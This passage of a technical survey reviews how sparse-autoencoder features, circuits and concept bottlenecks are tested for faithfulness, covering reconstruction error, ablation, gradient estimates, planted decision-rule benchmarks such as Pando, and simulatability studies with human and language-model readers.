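An activation vector h equals b + Dz + e, where z now stands for the feature values, D and b are the decoder's directions and offset, and e is the reconstruction error. If a tester changes z to z′ and inserts b + Dz′, the error disappears along with the edited features. To avoid this, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that puts the error back:

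h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z).

With this version, an edit that changes nothing returns the original vector.

The toy sparrow classifier from the first section shows how much this choice can matter. Its original score is 0.2, and a positive score means "sparrow". One active feature contributes −1.2 to the score, the other 1.0, and the error 0.4. The table gives the score for each test, with unwanted features set to zero.

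| Features kept | Error kept | Error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Only the feature contributing −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Only the feature contributing 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 |

Even the full set of features fails to reproduce "sparrow" without the error, while the empty set succeeds with it. Keeping the error is therefore right for measuring the effect of changing a feature, but in a sufficiency test it can make the features look responsible for something the error did. Reporting results with and without the error, along with the result for the empty set, shows when this happens.

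### Testing whole reconstructions on a naming task

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) ran an early set of these tests on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". The score was the log-probability of the right name minus that of the repeated name, "John". Earlier work had identified the parts of the model that do this task.

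To test sufficiency, Makelov and colleagues replaced the activations a in those parts with their reconstructions â and measured how much of the score remained. To test necessity, they replaced a with

(average of a) + (a − â),

which deletes the reconstruction but keeps the error. If the reconstruction were perfect, this edit would leave only the average, so they compared the resulting drop with the drop from using the average alone. For example, if the score falls from 3.0 to 0.5 with the average and to 1.0 with this edit, the reconstruction accounts for 2.0 of the 2.5 points lost, or 80%.

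They compared SAEs with a dictionary built from known facts about each sentence (the two names and their order). The feature for "the answer is Mary" was the average activation over sentences with that answer, minus the overall average. Three such features per activation were enough to do well on both tests. SAEs trained on sentences from the task did significantly worse, and those trained on general web text did even worse.

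These tests keep all of a dictionary's features. To test small sets, the researchers tried to change one fact, such as the order of the names, by editing as few features as possible. With the supervised dictionary, exchanging one feature for another had the same effect as swapping in the real activation from a changed sentence more than 80% of the time. With SAEs trained on the task, two to six edits could change the order of the names, but attempts to change the answer name had little success. With SAEs trained on web text, it often took 32 or more edits to have a clear effect.

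Task-trained SAEs with random, frozen feature directions did much worse than ordinary task-trained SAEs, and about as well as SAEs trained on web text. This editing test therefore separated learned directions from random ones better than the sparse-probing scores in the previous section did.

A dictionary can also lack a feature for something the model uses. In one part of GPT-2, removing the information about either name changed the score by about 0.5, but the SAEs learned many clear features for the answer name and few for the repeated name. An explanation drawn from these SAEs would tend to leave out the repeated name. The answer name's signal was slightly stronger, and when Makelov and colleagues weakened it, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated name.

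### Feature circuits for subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues searched for small circuits in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The model had to choose the right verb form in four kinds of sentences. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does" rather than "do". At every layer, the researchers applied SAEs to the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks (the two kinds of processing step in a transformer) and to the residual stream, the running total to which both blocks add their results.

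Running the model once per feature would have taken too long, so they estimated each feature's effect from a gradient. The simplest estimate is

effect ≈ (slope of the score with respect to the feature) × (replacement value − original value).

If the slope is 0.5 and the feature falls from 4 to 1, the estimated change is −1.5. The slope can change between those two values, so the estimate uses its average over ten points between them. The circuit consisted of all nodes whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold.

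A circuit of fewer than 100 feature nodes was enough for most of the model's performance, while a circuit built from neurons needed about 1,500 of them to reach half. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the performance, but it took hundreds of neurons to get the same effect.

The figure of 100 looks smaller than it might otherwise, partly because the researchers counted the reconstruction error at each place as a possible node. These errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in activations, and a single error node is a whole vector that can carry many kinds of information. Removing the errors from the residual stream severely damaged the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be, while removing those from the attention and MLP blocks did less harm. Some of the circuit's computation therefore happens in error nodes that nobody can label with a concept.

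Second, Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, leaving the earlier layers intact. Early features mostly respond to particular words, so features chosen on one set of sentences may not cover the words in another. The result therefore shows only that fewer than 100 nodes are mostly enough once the early layers have processed the words.

A circuit that a person can read may also be much less faithful than a larger one. For sentences with a relative clause, the researchers raised the threshold to get a circuit small enough to annotate by hand. The features in this 86-node circuit suggested a plausible procedure, in which the model detects whether the subject is singular or plural and carries this information past the clause. But the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, so about four-fifths of the behaviour required other nodes.

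In another experiment, the same researchers edited a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. On biographies balanced by gender, accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. This is good evidence that the classifier relied on gender through those 55 features. It doesn't show that the other 12 are sufficient to identify the profession, because the researchers left the rest of the model in place.

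Training a model with sparse weights can make its circuits interpretable without an SAE, which avoids the SAE's reconstruction error. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on Python code with as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero. One circuit, which decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss. Replacing all nodes outside a circuit with their average values preserved performance, and deleting the circuit severely damaged it. However, sparse models are very inefficient to train, and explaining an existing model this way requires training a sparse one alongside it.

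### Certifying a model through its reconstructions

For ordinary models, it would be useful to know in advance when a tester can safely drop the reconstruction error. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, approach this by replacing the activations at one layer with SAE reconstructions and treating the result as a proxy for the model. They prove that

model's loss ≤ proxy's loss + reconstruction gap + Δη.

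The loss measures, in bits, how poorly a model predicts the next token. The reconstruction gap is the average absolute difference between the model's loss and the proxy's on the same text. The proxy can use only features that appeared in an earlier sample of text, and η is the share of new texts that need some other feature. Since the loss can vary by at most Δ, those texts add at most Δη on average. The full certificate also includes a margin to account for the limited number of test texts.

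A certificate counts as informative if this total is lower than the loss from giving every token equal probability, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. The table shows four of the eight layers the researchers tested, and its figures leave out the margin for sample size. The last column is the share of cases in which the proxy and the model had the same most likely token.

| Layer | Proxy's loss | Reconstruction gap | Total | Same top token |
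|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 could not have passed with any amount of text. Reconstructions at early layers were less accurate, and later layers then amplified the errors. GPT-2 Small showed much less difference between layers, so this isn't a general rule. The researchers also kept only the 64 largest features at each token, but some of these SAEs may not have been trained to work that way.

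Passing is a low standard for explaining decisions. At three of the four Llama layers that passed, the proxy and the model chose the same top token less than half the time. The certificate bounds the model's loss on the correct next token, so it concerns the correct labels more than whether the proxy and the model agree. The permitted features also make up nearly the whole dictionary, with 130,700 of 131,072 permitted at layer 30. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that the certificate does not certify what individual features mean or cause.

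### Whether a circuit holds across examples and tasks

A circuit chosen by its average effect may not describe how the model handles any particular input. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of nodes with the largest estimated effects. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes selected for at least half of the examples.

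They then measured consistency, the average share of an example's nodes that belong to the task's circuit. The median across models and tasks was 88.6% when the nodes were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons. A tenth of the neurons is at least 22,900 per example, so only about 900 of those would typically belong to the shared circuit.

To measure necessity, Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of node types:

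necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / full accuracy.

Suppose a model is 90% accurate, and its accuracy falls to 80% without the random set of nodes and to 35% without the circuit. The necessity is then (0.8 − 0.35) / 0.9 = 0.5. The random set is needed as a control because removing any large set of nodes can damage a model.

Even with that control, a circuit could be important simply because every task needs it. The researchers therefore measured specificity by comparing how much accuracy on a task falls when its own circuit is removed with how much it falls when other tasks' circuits are removed. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points for heads and blocks, so their circuits were not specific to a task, although they were consistent. Neuron circuits were specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but they were not consistent.

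In Gemma-2-2B, SAE features behaved much like neurons. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's full accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, and the features were only slightly more consistent. These results concern necessity, for circuits that start from a tenth of all nodes, so they don't rule out small sufficient sets. They do suggest that a single list of features for a task can leave out most of what matters for a given example.

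The method of choosing nodes matters too. For the same task, two standard methods produced circuits of heads and blocks with an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits. One of those methods produced circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56 on average.

### Finding circuits without interventions

Estimating effects requires running the model forwards and backwards on every example, which becomes expensive for large models. *CircuitLasso*, a method that Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) present in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, needs only the activations from ordinary forward runs. To connect the features Z₁ at one layer with the features Z₂ at a later one, it finds the matrix A that minimises

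‖Z₂ − AᵀZ₁‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

The first term measures how well the earlier features predict the later ones, and the second sets most entries of A to zero. Each nonzero entry becomes an arrow in the circuit. The model's layers run in a fixed order, so every arrow points from an earlier layer to a later one. A similar regression links features to the final prediction.

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as two gradient-based methods, and faster, on a benchmark of 16 small models with known circuits and on the naming task from GPT-2. That comparison used the models' own components. For SAE features, the evidence is a case study and an application to a classifier. The regression also becomes large, because there are about 268 million possible arrows between two dictionaries of 16,384 features.

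Yin and colleagues describe the regression as a simplified stand-in for the model's computation. It assumes linear relations, and features missing from the analysis can distort the arrows. It also doesn't optimise faithfulness, so a CircuitLasso circuit still needs an ablation test. For instance, if two features always occur together, the regression can't show which of them the later layers use.

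### Why observed activations don't determine an intervention's effect

Features that occur together are a problem for any method based on ordinary runs. Suppose features x₁ and x₂ are equal on every input, and consider four possible models of how the output depends on them.

| Output | When both features equal 2 | Effect of adding 1 to x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | +1 |
| x₂ | 2 | 0 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 2 | +3 |
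| 2x₂ − x₁ | 2 | −1 |

All four give the same output on every natural input. No correlation, average or probe computed from such inputs can distinguish them, yet the intervention's effect differs among them in both size and direction.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version. Suppose the average edit isn't a linear combination of the differences between activation vectors in the data. Then one can add a linear term to the output function that is zero on all the observed data but has any chosen slope along the edit. The edit's effect could therefore be any number, unless something else is known about the function. In their experiments, each group had at most 11 prompts, whose differences span at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical edit lay outside that span.

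For a model with available weights, gradients supply the missing information. Guo and colleagues define the quantity they want as

α = average of (edit · gradient of the output),

which is the intervention's effect to a first approximation. They then compare it with the change a linear probe would predict, and show that the difference has exactly three parts:

- **Curvature.** The probe fits one slope across many prompts, which can differ from the model's average slope at each prompt.
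- **Omitted variables.** Other activations vary with the feature in the data, but the edit leaves them alone. This is the problem in the table above.
- **Varying edits.** Setting a feature to zero is a larger change on some prompts than on others, and the model may be more sensitive on those prompts.

The researchers tested this on four language models. They set single features to zero while keeping the reconstruction error, then checked if each method predicted whether the answer's log-probability would rise or fall.

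| Model | Gradient correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The figures cover only ablations that had some effect. The probes did worse than a coin flip partly because a prediction of exactly zero counted as wrong. Each probe read its feature only at the last token, so if the feature was active only at earlier tokens, the probe predicted no change. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a real estimated effect, but the probes predicted one close to zero.

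The probe coefficients were even less accurate about the size of an effect than about its direction. When the researchers made small changes along feature directions with large probe coefficients, the gradient estimated the effect almost exactly, but the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Ablating the feature that ranked first on an observational score barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was a quarter as large. The researchers picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it only illustrates the gap between a feature's rank and its effect.

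Gradient estimates are reliable for small changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the estimates for most features were off by more than half of the estimated effect. A sufficiency test may also replace thousands of features together, and their combined effect can differ greatly from the sum of the separate estimates. Gradients are therefore useful for choosing which features to test, but the tester still has to run the edited model. Guo and colleagues also leave open whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour.

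### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers about what the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a direction can combine two unrelated parts. One part differs between the two inputs but has no influence on the output. The other could influence the output but is dormant (it has the same value for both inputs). When activation along the combined direction is copied from one input to the other, the difference in the first part turns on the second.

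Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example with three activations, where the output is the sum of the second and third. Input A has activations (2, 0, 1) and output 1, and input B has activations (0, 0, 0) and output 0. The third activation accounts for the entire difference between the two outputs.

Suppose we now copy from A to B only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. A's component along it is √2 and B's is 0, so the edit adds √2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0) to B. B's output becomes 1, as if the edit had transferred the right concept. But the third activation hasn't changed, and the output now comes from the second activation, which is zero for both original inputs. An SAE feature with this direction would therefore pass the test even though it explains the model incorrectly.

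Testing the parts separately reveals the problem, because the output is 0 each time. Copying only the first activation gives (2, 0, 0), and copying only the second gives (0, 0, 0).

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 on the naming task, in an MLP layer that contributes very little to the behaviour. They found others in tests of factual recall. They argue that edits to the residual stream are less prone to this problem, and they found a direction that passed further checks. Other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation because a part that looks dormant may be two active parts that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is unlikely to explain all cases.

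Copying the model's state along one learned direction can also have a larger effect than copying the entire state at that point. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of the whole state. If the whole state changes a score by 1 and one direction changes it by 3, the rest must change it by −2. The larger effect doesn't mean that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

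In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a film-review task in a small Qwen model, a learned direction just before the output moved the score three times as far as switching the whole input did. The training method rewarded directions for having a larger effect. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared, so most of it came from the training method. They recommend reporting the whole-state effect next to the effect of any learned direction. That check would not catch the three-activation example, because the direction and the whole state both change the output by exactly 1.

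### Redundant pathways that hide a feature's use

Ablation can also miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose two features both signal a plural subject, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. If both have an activation of 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. A tester who ablates one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Gradients would also miss both features, because a small change in either has no effect while the sum is above the cap.

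Here each feature is sufficient but not necessary, like the flat bill of the duck on water. Makelov and colleagues (2023) cite evidence of a less obvious redundancy in some language models, where normally inactive backup components take over when a tester ablates another component. The ablation then measures how well the model compensates rather than what the ablated component was doing before.

This makes a null result hard to interpret. When Li and Subramani removed the neuron circuit for the naming task, accuracy on that task didn't change. The neurons may have been irrelevant, or other parts of the model may have done the same job. The null result for the Qwen feature has the same two possible explanations.

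Ablating features in groups can help distinguish these explanations. If removing x₁ and x₂ together has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, they are probably redundant. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million possible pairs, and even more larger groups, so testers need a way to choose candidates. Starting with features that respond to the same inputs is reasonable, but it would miss a backup component that is inactive until the ablation.

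## Tests with a known decision rule, and tests of whether a reader can predict the decision

Ablation results are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows what rule an ordinary model follows. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing a rule themselves and training a model to follow it. They then know which variables the answer depends on, so they can detect when a small set of concepts predicts well for the wrong reason.

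Suppose a tester trains the duck detector to output "duck" when an image shows webbed feet and water, or a flat bill. If webbed feet and flat bills always occur together in the test data, webbed feet alone predict the output perfectly. A tester who knows the rule can see that this explanation is incomplete and can check it on an image of a gull on a beach, with webbed feet but no water or flat bill. The training data must include such images too. Otherwise the model might learn that webbed feet alone make a duck, and the tester would be wrong about the model's rule.

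### Decision trees planted in a language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of the small language model Gemma-2-2B-instruct, each to follow its own randomly chosen decision tree. Every input described a case using ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with whole numbers. Each model answered yes or no to one of three questions: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violated policy. Each tree used between one and four fields. One model given the car question, for example, answered yes for any used car, regardless of the other nine fields.

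Each model trained on 100,000 cases written in about 1,000 sentence patterns. The researchers kept only models that were more than 95% accurate on a pattern that was not in the training data. To confirm which fields mattered, they changed each field 10,000 times with the others fixed and counted it as relevant if the output changed more than 1% of the time.

A language model might state its rule when asked, and then nobody would need to look inside it. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a third of the models to give only answers, a third to add the true reason, and a third to add a false reason taken from a tree with entirely different fields.

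Two language models served as the investigator. GPT-5.1 saw ten random cases with the planted model's decisions and wrote a rule, which GPT-4.1 then applied to 90 other cases. The score was the share of those 90 cases in which GPT-4.1's prediction matched the planted model's decision. A second score, F1, compared the fields named in the rule with the relevant fields.

Each investigator could also receive one extra kind of information about the same ten cases:

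- **Stated reason.** The planted model's continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because".
- **Gradients.** How strongly the answer responds to small changes in the words of each field. A variant called RelP modifies the gradient calculation to trace relevance back through the network.
- **SAE features.** About 20 features from each of the 26 layers, chosen by their estimated effect on the answer, with written descriptions.
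- **Logit lens.** The words the model would favour if its output were computed from an earlier layer.
- **Circuit tracing.** A graph of described features and their estimated effects on one another and on the answer.

Two further baselines used the ten labelled cases without a language model. One copied the decision for the most similar labelled case. The other, a tree vote, drew 200,000 random trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten cases, and took a majority vote of the rest. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which reuses this protocol, treats the investigator with no extra information and the nearest-case method as a floor, because some rules are easy to infer from the labelled cases.

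The table gives agreement in per cent for the three groups of models. The last column gives the F1 score for naming the right fields in models trained to give only answers.

| Extra information | Answers only | True reason | False reason | Fields (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
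| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| None, tree vote | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |
| None, nearest case | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 | – |

### When internal information helped

Gradients were the only internal information that helped. RelP raised agreement by about four to six points over the ten labelled cases alone. SAE features made no measurable difference, although each figure is uncertain by about two points, so they could have had a small effect. Reading the model's stated reason was the best method when that reason was the true one, but it was worse than having no extra information when the reason was false.

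Part of the gradients' advantage was available without looking inside the model. The tree vote beat the investigator with SAE features in all three groups and nearly matched RelP on models that gave false reasons, though it had an unfair advantage because it used the fact that the rule was a tree. Even so, it was ten points behind RelP at identifying the right fields in the answers-only models, so the gradients did add information about what the decision depended on.

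Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. If Y is the model's decision on a new case X, D the labelled cases, V the stated reason and W the tool's output, then

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The information I is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A gain of five points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, which is very little. If the tool adds no information about the decision beyond D, V and X, the gain is zero. The limit applies to an ideal investigator. A real one can do worse with extra information, as GPT-5.1 apparently did with circuit tracing in two of the three groups.

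Knowing the right fields often wasn't enough to predict the decision. In the answers-only models, the ten labelled cases alone gave 94.4% agreement when the rule used one field and 57.2% when it used four. With four fields, RelP raised agreement only to 60.8%, even though it increased the F1 score for identifying the fields from 34.0% to 56.7%. A tree that uses four fields has 15 branching points, each of which can have a different threshold. A reader who has only a list of the fields doesn't know which combinations of values lead to "yes", even though those values determine the output.

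### Why the SAE features did not help

A weak result could be due to the investigator rather than the tools, so Zhong and colleagues also examined the tools' output directly in 80 car models. For the SAE features, they counted how often the descriptions mentioned each field and checked whether the count was higher when the field was part of the rule. The AUC was 0.50 to 0.51, which is no better than guessing. It was 0.90 for RelP and 0.85 for plain gradients.

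For the model that approved every used car, for example, the features with the largest estimated effects had descriptions about programming, lists and artistic expression. When the researchers kept only features with car-related descriptions, some concerned the car's condition, but others concerned BMW, model years or safety. Such features respond to what the text mentions, whether or not the decision depends on it. An explanation built from them could list plausible concepts and still omit the model's decision rule.

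Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent try 78 versions of the investigator over about 25 hours. Its best version scored one or two points higher than RelP, and its experiments with SAE features lowered the score.

These results concern how useful described features are as evidence for a reader. They don't show whether the model would make the same decisions if a few SAE features were kept and the rest ablated. The SAEs also came from the original Gemma, before the researchers trained the rules into it, so they may have lacked features for what that training added. Mixing general text into the training data, which might have kept the model closer to the original, did not give the SAE features a clear advantage.

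Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that fail on such simple rules are unlikely to succeed on harder, realistic ones. This is reasonable for rules a model learns in brief fine-tuning, but less certain for decisions based on concepts it learned in its original training, because SAE features are most likely to represent those concepts.

Results for small sets were more encouraging in a study of ordinary classifiers. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted variables named after vocabulary words from the internal activations of fine-tuned language-model classifiers, then learned one set of rules for all inputs. Across six two-class tasks, a rule with one variable matched 76.7% of a classifier's decisions on average, and rules with 16 variables matched 88.8%. Most studies of concept bottlenecks don't report this agreement with the classifier. But there was no planted rule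 to compare against, so high agreement can't confirm that the classifier used those variables.

### Planted rules for concept bottlenecks

Skirzyński and colleagues built similar tests for concept bottlenecks, including one with the invented robots they used to study leakage. A program draws 7,680 different robots and labels each a Glorp or a Drent using a rule about its body parts. The researchers can change the rule, the frequency of each part, the image resolution and the share of missing concept labels. They can also present the robots as text or tables, and choose which concepts the bottleneck may use.

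The main rule gives each robot a score:

- 6 points for each of five features: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears;
- 8 points for pointy feet;
- minus 3 for knees and minus 2 for elbows;
- minus 16.5 in every case.

A positive score makes the robot a Glorp and a negative one a Drent, with some random exceptions when the score is close to zero. A predictor given every part would be right 99% of the time.

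The bottleneck based on the true rule used only seven of the rule's eight concepts, because the researchers deliberately left out elbows. A robot with flat feet, no knees and three of the five features scores 1.5 without elbows and −0.5 with them, so the sign of its score depends on the missing concept. Under the known rule, if all combinations of parts are equally common, the best possible predictor from the seven concepts is right about 93% of the time. The bottleneck reached 92.0% after the researchers corrected its uncertain concepts, so it had little left to gain from those seven concepts.

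A more realistic concept list did worse. The training pictures showed only six of the ten kinds of foot, and the simulated annotators listed each of the six as a separate concept. In the test pictures, 40% of the robots had feet of a new kind, so all six foot concepts were false. If such a robot has two of the five features and neither knees nor elbows, its score is 3.5 with pointy feet and −4.5 with flat feet, but the concept values are the same in both cases.

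With every uncertain concept corrected, the bottleneck was right on 77% of the robots with new feet and 92% of the others. On the same assumption of equal frequencies, 77% is about the best any predictor could do from these concepts on the new feet, so the errors came from the concept list, not the classifier. Overall, the corrected bottleneck was about two points less accurate than an ordinary network, which reached 88%. A sufficiency test on the original training data would not have revealed the gap, because every robot there had one of the six listed kinds of foot.

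Three other bottleneck designs pass extra information about the image to the label predictor, so they could in principle make up for the missing concept. None of them beat the ordinary network with this list, even after perfect corrections, and Skirzyński and colleagues traced each failure to a different cause:

- **CEM** represents each concept with a vector. A probe trained on robots with new feet could tell pointy from flat with 99% accuracy, but a probe trained on the familiar kinds managed only 30% to 90%. The information was there in a form that the label predictor had not learned to use.
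- **ProbCBM** replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". For a concept it couldn't detect, the two vectors were almost identical, so correcting the concept changed little.
- **ECBM** uses a shared image representation to predict concepts and labels. Learning the incomplete concept list made that representation worse, and removing this part of the training raised accuracy by eight points.

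A concept can also look unnecessary because the model detects it badly. At the resolution used, the concept detectors did no better than chance at detecting whether a robot had knees. Forcing the weight on knees to zero made the bottleneck more accurate when its concept predictions were left uncorrected, so a search for a small, accurate set of concepts would have dropped knees. But with the weight at zero, correcting all the concepts raised accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight before. The label still depended on knees, but the bottleneck could no longer use the correct value.

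The task in the researchers' second benchmark is to decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. Each of the 27 concepts represents whether one row, column or block contains every digit once. One broken constraint is enough to prove a board invalid, but a board is valid only if all 27 constraints hold, so no short list of concepts can explain a "valid" decision.

Small concept errors add up under this rule. With clear images, the detectors classified 97.5% of individual constraints correctly, yet about a quarter of boards had at least one wrong concept. With blurry images, these figures were 92.3% and 59%. If the errors were independent, about half of the clear boards and nearly nine in ten of the blurry ones would have at least one error, so the errors probably clustered on certain boards. Splitting the problem into concepts still helped greatly. When the models could decline to judge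 some boards but had to be 99% accurate on the rest, a standard bottleneck judged 80% of the clear boards and an ordinary network judged only 3%.

Skirzyński and colleagues expect their findings, but not the exact accuracies, to carry over to real tasks that share the underlying mechanism. One finding did carry over in a small check on real images of 25 bird species from CUB. When given the true concept values, a bottleneck with automatically labelled concepts fell from 84.8% to 44.5% accuracy, while one trained on human annotations rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from a single training run.

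### Asking a reader to predict the model

Tests with planted rules show whether an explanation contains the right variables, but not whether a reader can use it to predict the model's outputs. Simulatability is how well a reader, either a person or another model, can make those predictions after studying the explanation. The score measures how closely the predictions match the model's outputs, even where those outputs are wrong.

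In an early test with human annotators, Wong and colleagues examined whether their sparse final layers, described earlier, were easier to understand. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, they showed annotators five features that the final layer used for that class, without naming the class. Each feature came with its weight and a picture synthesised to activate it strongly. The annotators then picked which of three images best matched the features. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the chosen image the highest probability of belonging to the class.

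| Correct image | Dense final layer | Sparse final layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.61% | 63.02% |
| From the class | 44.02% | 72.22% |
| From another class | 30.64% | 57.33% |

Guessing would give 33.33%. The last row is the most informative because it covers cases where the model's highest-rated image did not belong to the class. Annotators given the sparse layer still did well, so they were not just recognising the object.

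The task was easier than predicting a decision, however, because annotators had to find the strongest of three images for that class rather than choose among 1,000 classes. One image came from the top 0.01% for the class, and the others from the 98th to 99th and the 90th to 95th percentiles. The five features were also chosen at random from those with substantial weights. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class, while the dense layer had 2,048 available, so five features probably covered much less of the dense layer's score than of the sparse layer's.

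### A language model as the reader

Studies with people are expensive, which makes it hard to compare many explanation methods. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, replaced the human reader with a language model. They explained text classifiers that sorted biographies by occupation, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. The test has three phases:

1. **Introduction.** The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the most important concepts for each class.
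2. **Learning.** It may then see 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts that mattered for each one.
3. **Evaluation.** It predicts the classifier's outputs on 20 new texts, with no explanations, since these could give away the answer.

The classifier was wrong on half of the 40 texts, so a simulator that ignored the explanation and gave the correct labels would match it only about half the time. This sample therefore separates predicting the classifier's output from predicting the correct label much better than a random sample would.

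Poché and colleagues compared concepts from several sources. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, and singular value decomposition (SVD) is closely related to PCA. The table shows the average change in agreement compared with giving no explanation, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator.

| Source of concepts | Change in points |
|---|---|
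| Non-negative matrix factorisation | +7.6 |
| SAE | +3.9 |
| ICA | +3.5 |
| The network's own neurons | +2.1 |
| PCA | −1.8 |
| SVD | −2.8 |

The gains are small compared with their standard deviations of 12 to 15 points across experiments. The first figure covers only classifiers with non-negative activations, because the method requires them. Two Gemini models produced broadly similar rankings on a smaller set of experiments. Poché and colleagues used a fairly basic SAE and expect newer kinds to do better.

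Explanations could preserve information about the outputs that a reader couldn't use. Across methods, the completeness score had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with simulatability. The share of concepts active at once had a correlation of −0.62 with simulatability, so sparser explanations tended to be easier to use. Naming a concept by the five words that activated it most strongly worked better than matching it to a label suggested by a language model. Those labels did worse than no explanation on two of the four datasets.

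The simulator's own knowledge can hide the effect of an explanation. When the classes had their real names, explanations changed agreement by less than two points on average, probably because GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself. Poché and colleagues therefore replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0". Explanations then raised agreement by 15 points when the simulator had no example predictions and by about 6 when it had 20. Part of that gain may come from the simulator working out what the classes are, since a list that links Class_0 to "surgery" and "scalpel" reveals the occupation even if it contains no information about the classifier's mistakes.

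Adding the concepts that mattered for individual texts did not help once the simulator had the list of concepts for each class. Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators did not really understand the classifier, and suspect that the main obstacle is how the concepts are presented.

A simulated reader is therefore most useful for comparing explanations under identical conditions. Poché and colleagues cite evidence that conclusions from such readers tend to agree with human studies, but acknowledge that nobody has shown people would rank these methods in the same order. A language model may make connections a person would miss, or ignore a picture or phrase that would help a person. A study with people would need the same precautions: classes without recognisable names, many cases where the model is wrong, and a comparison group that sees the model's example predictions but no concepts.
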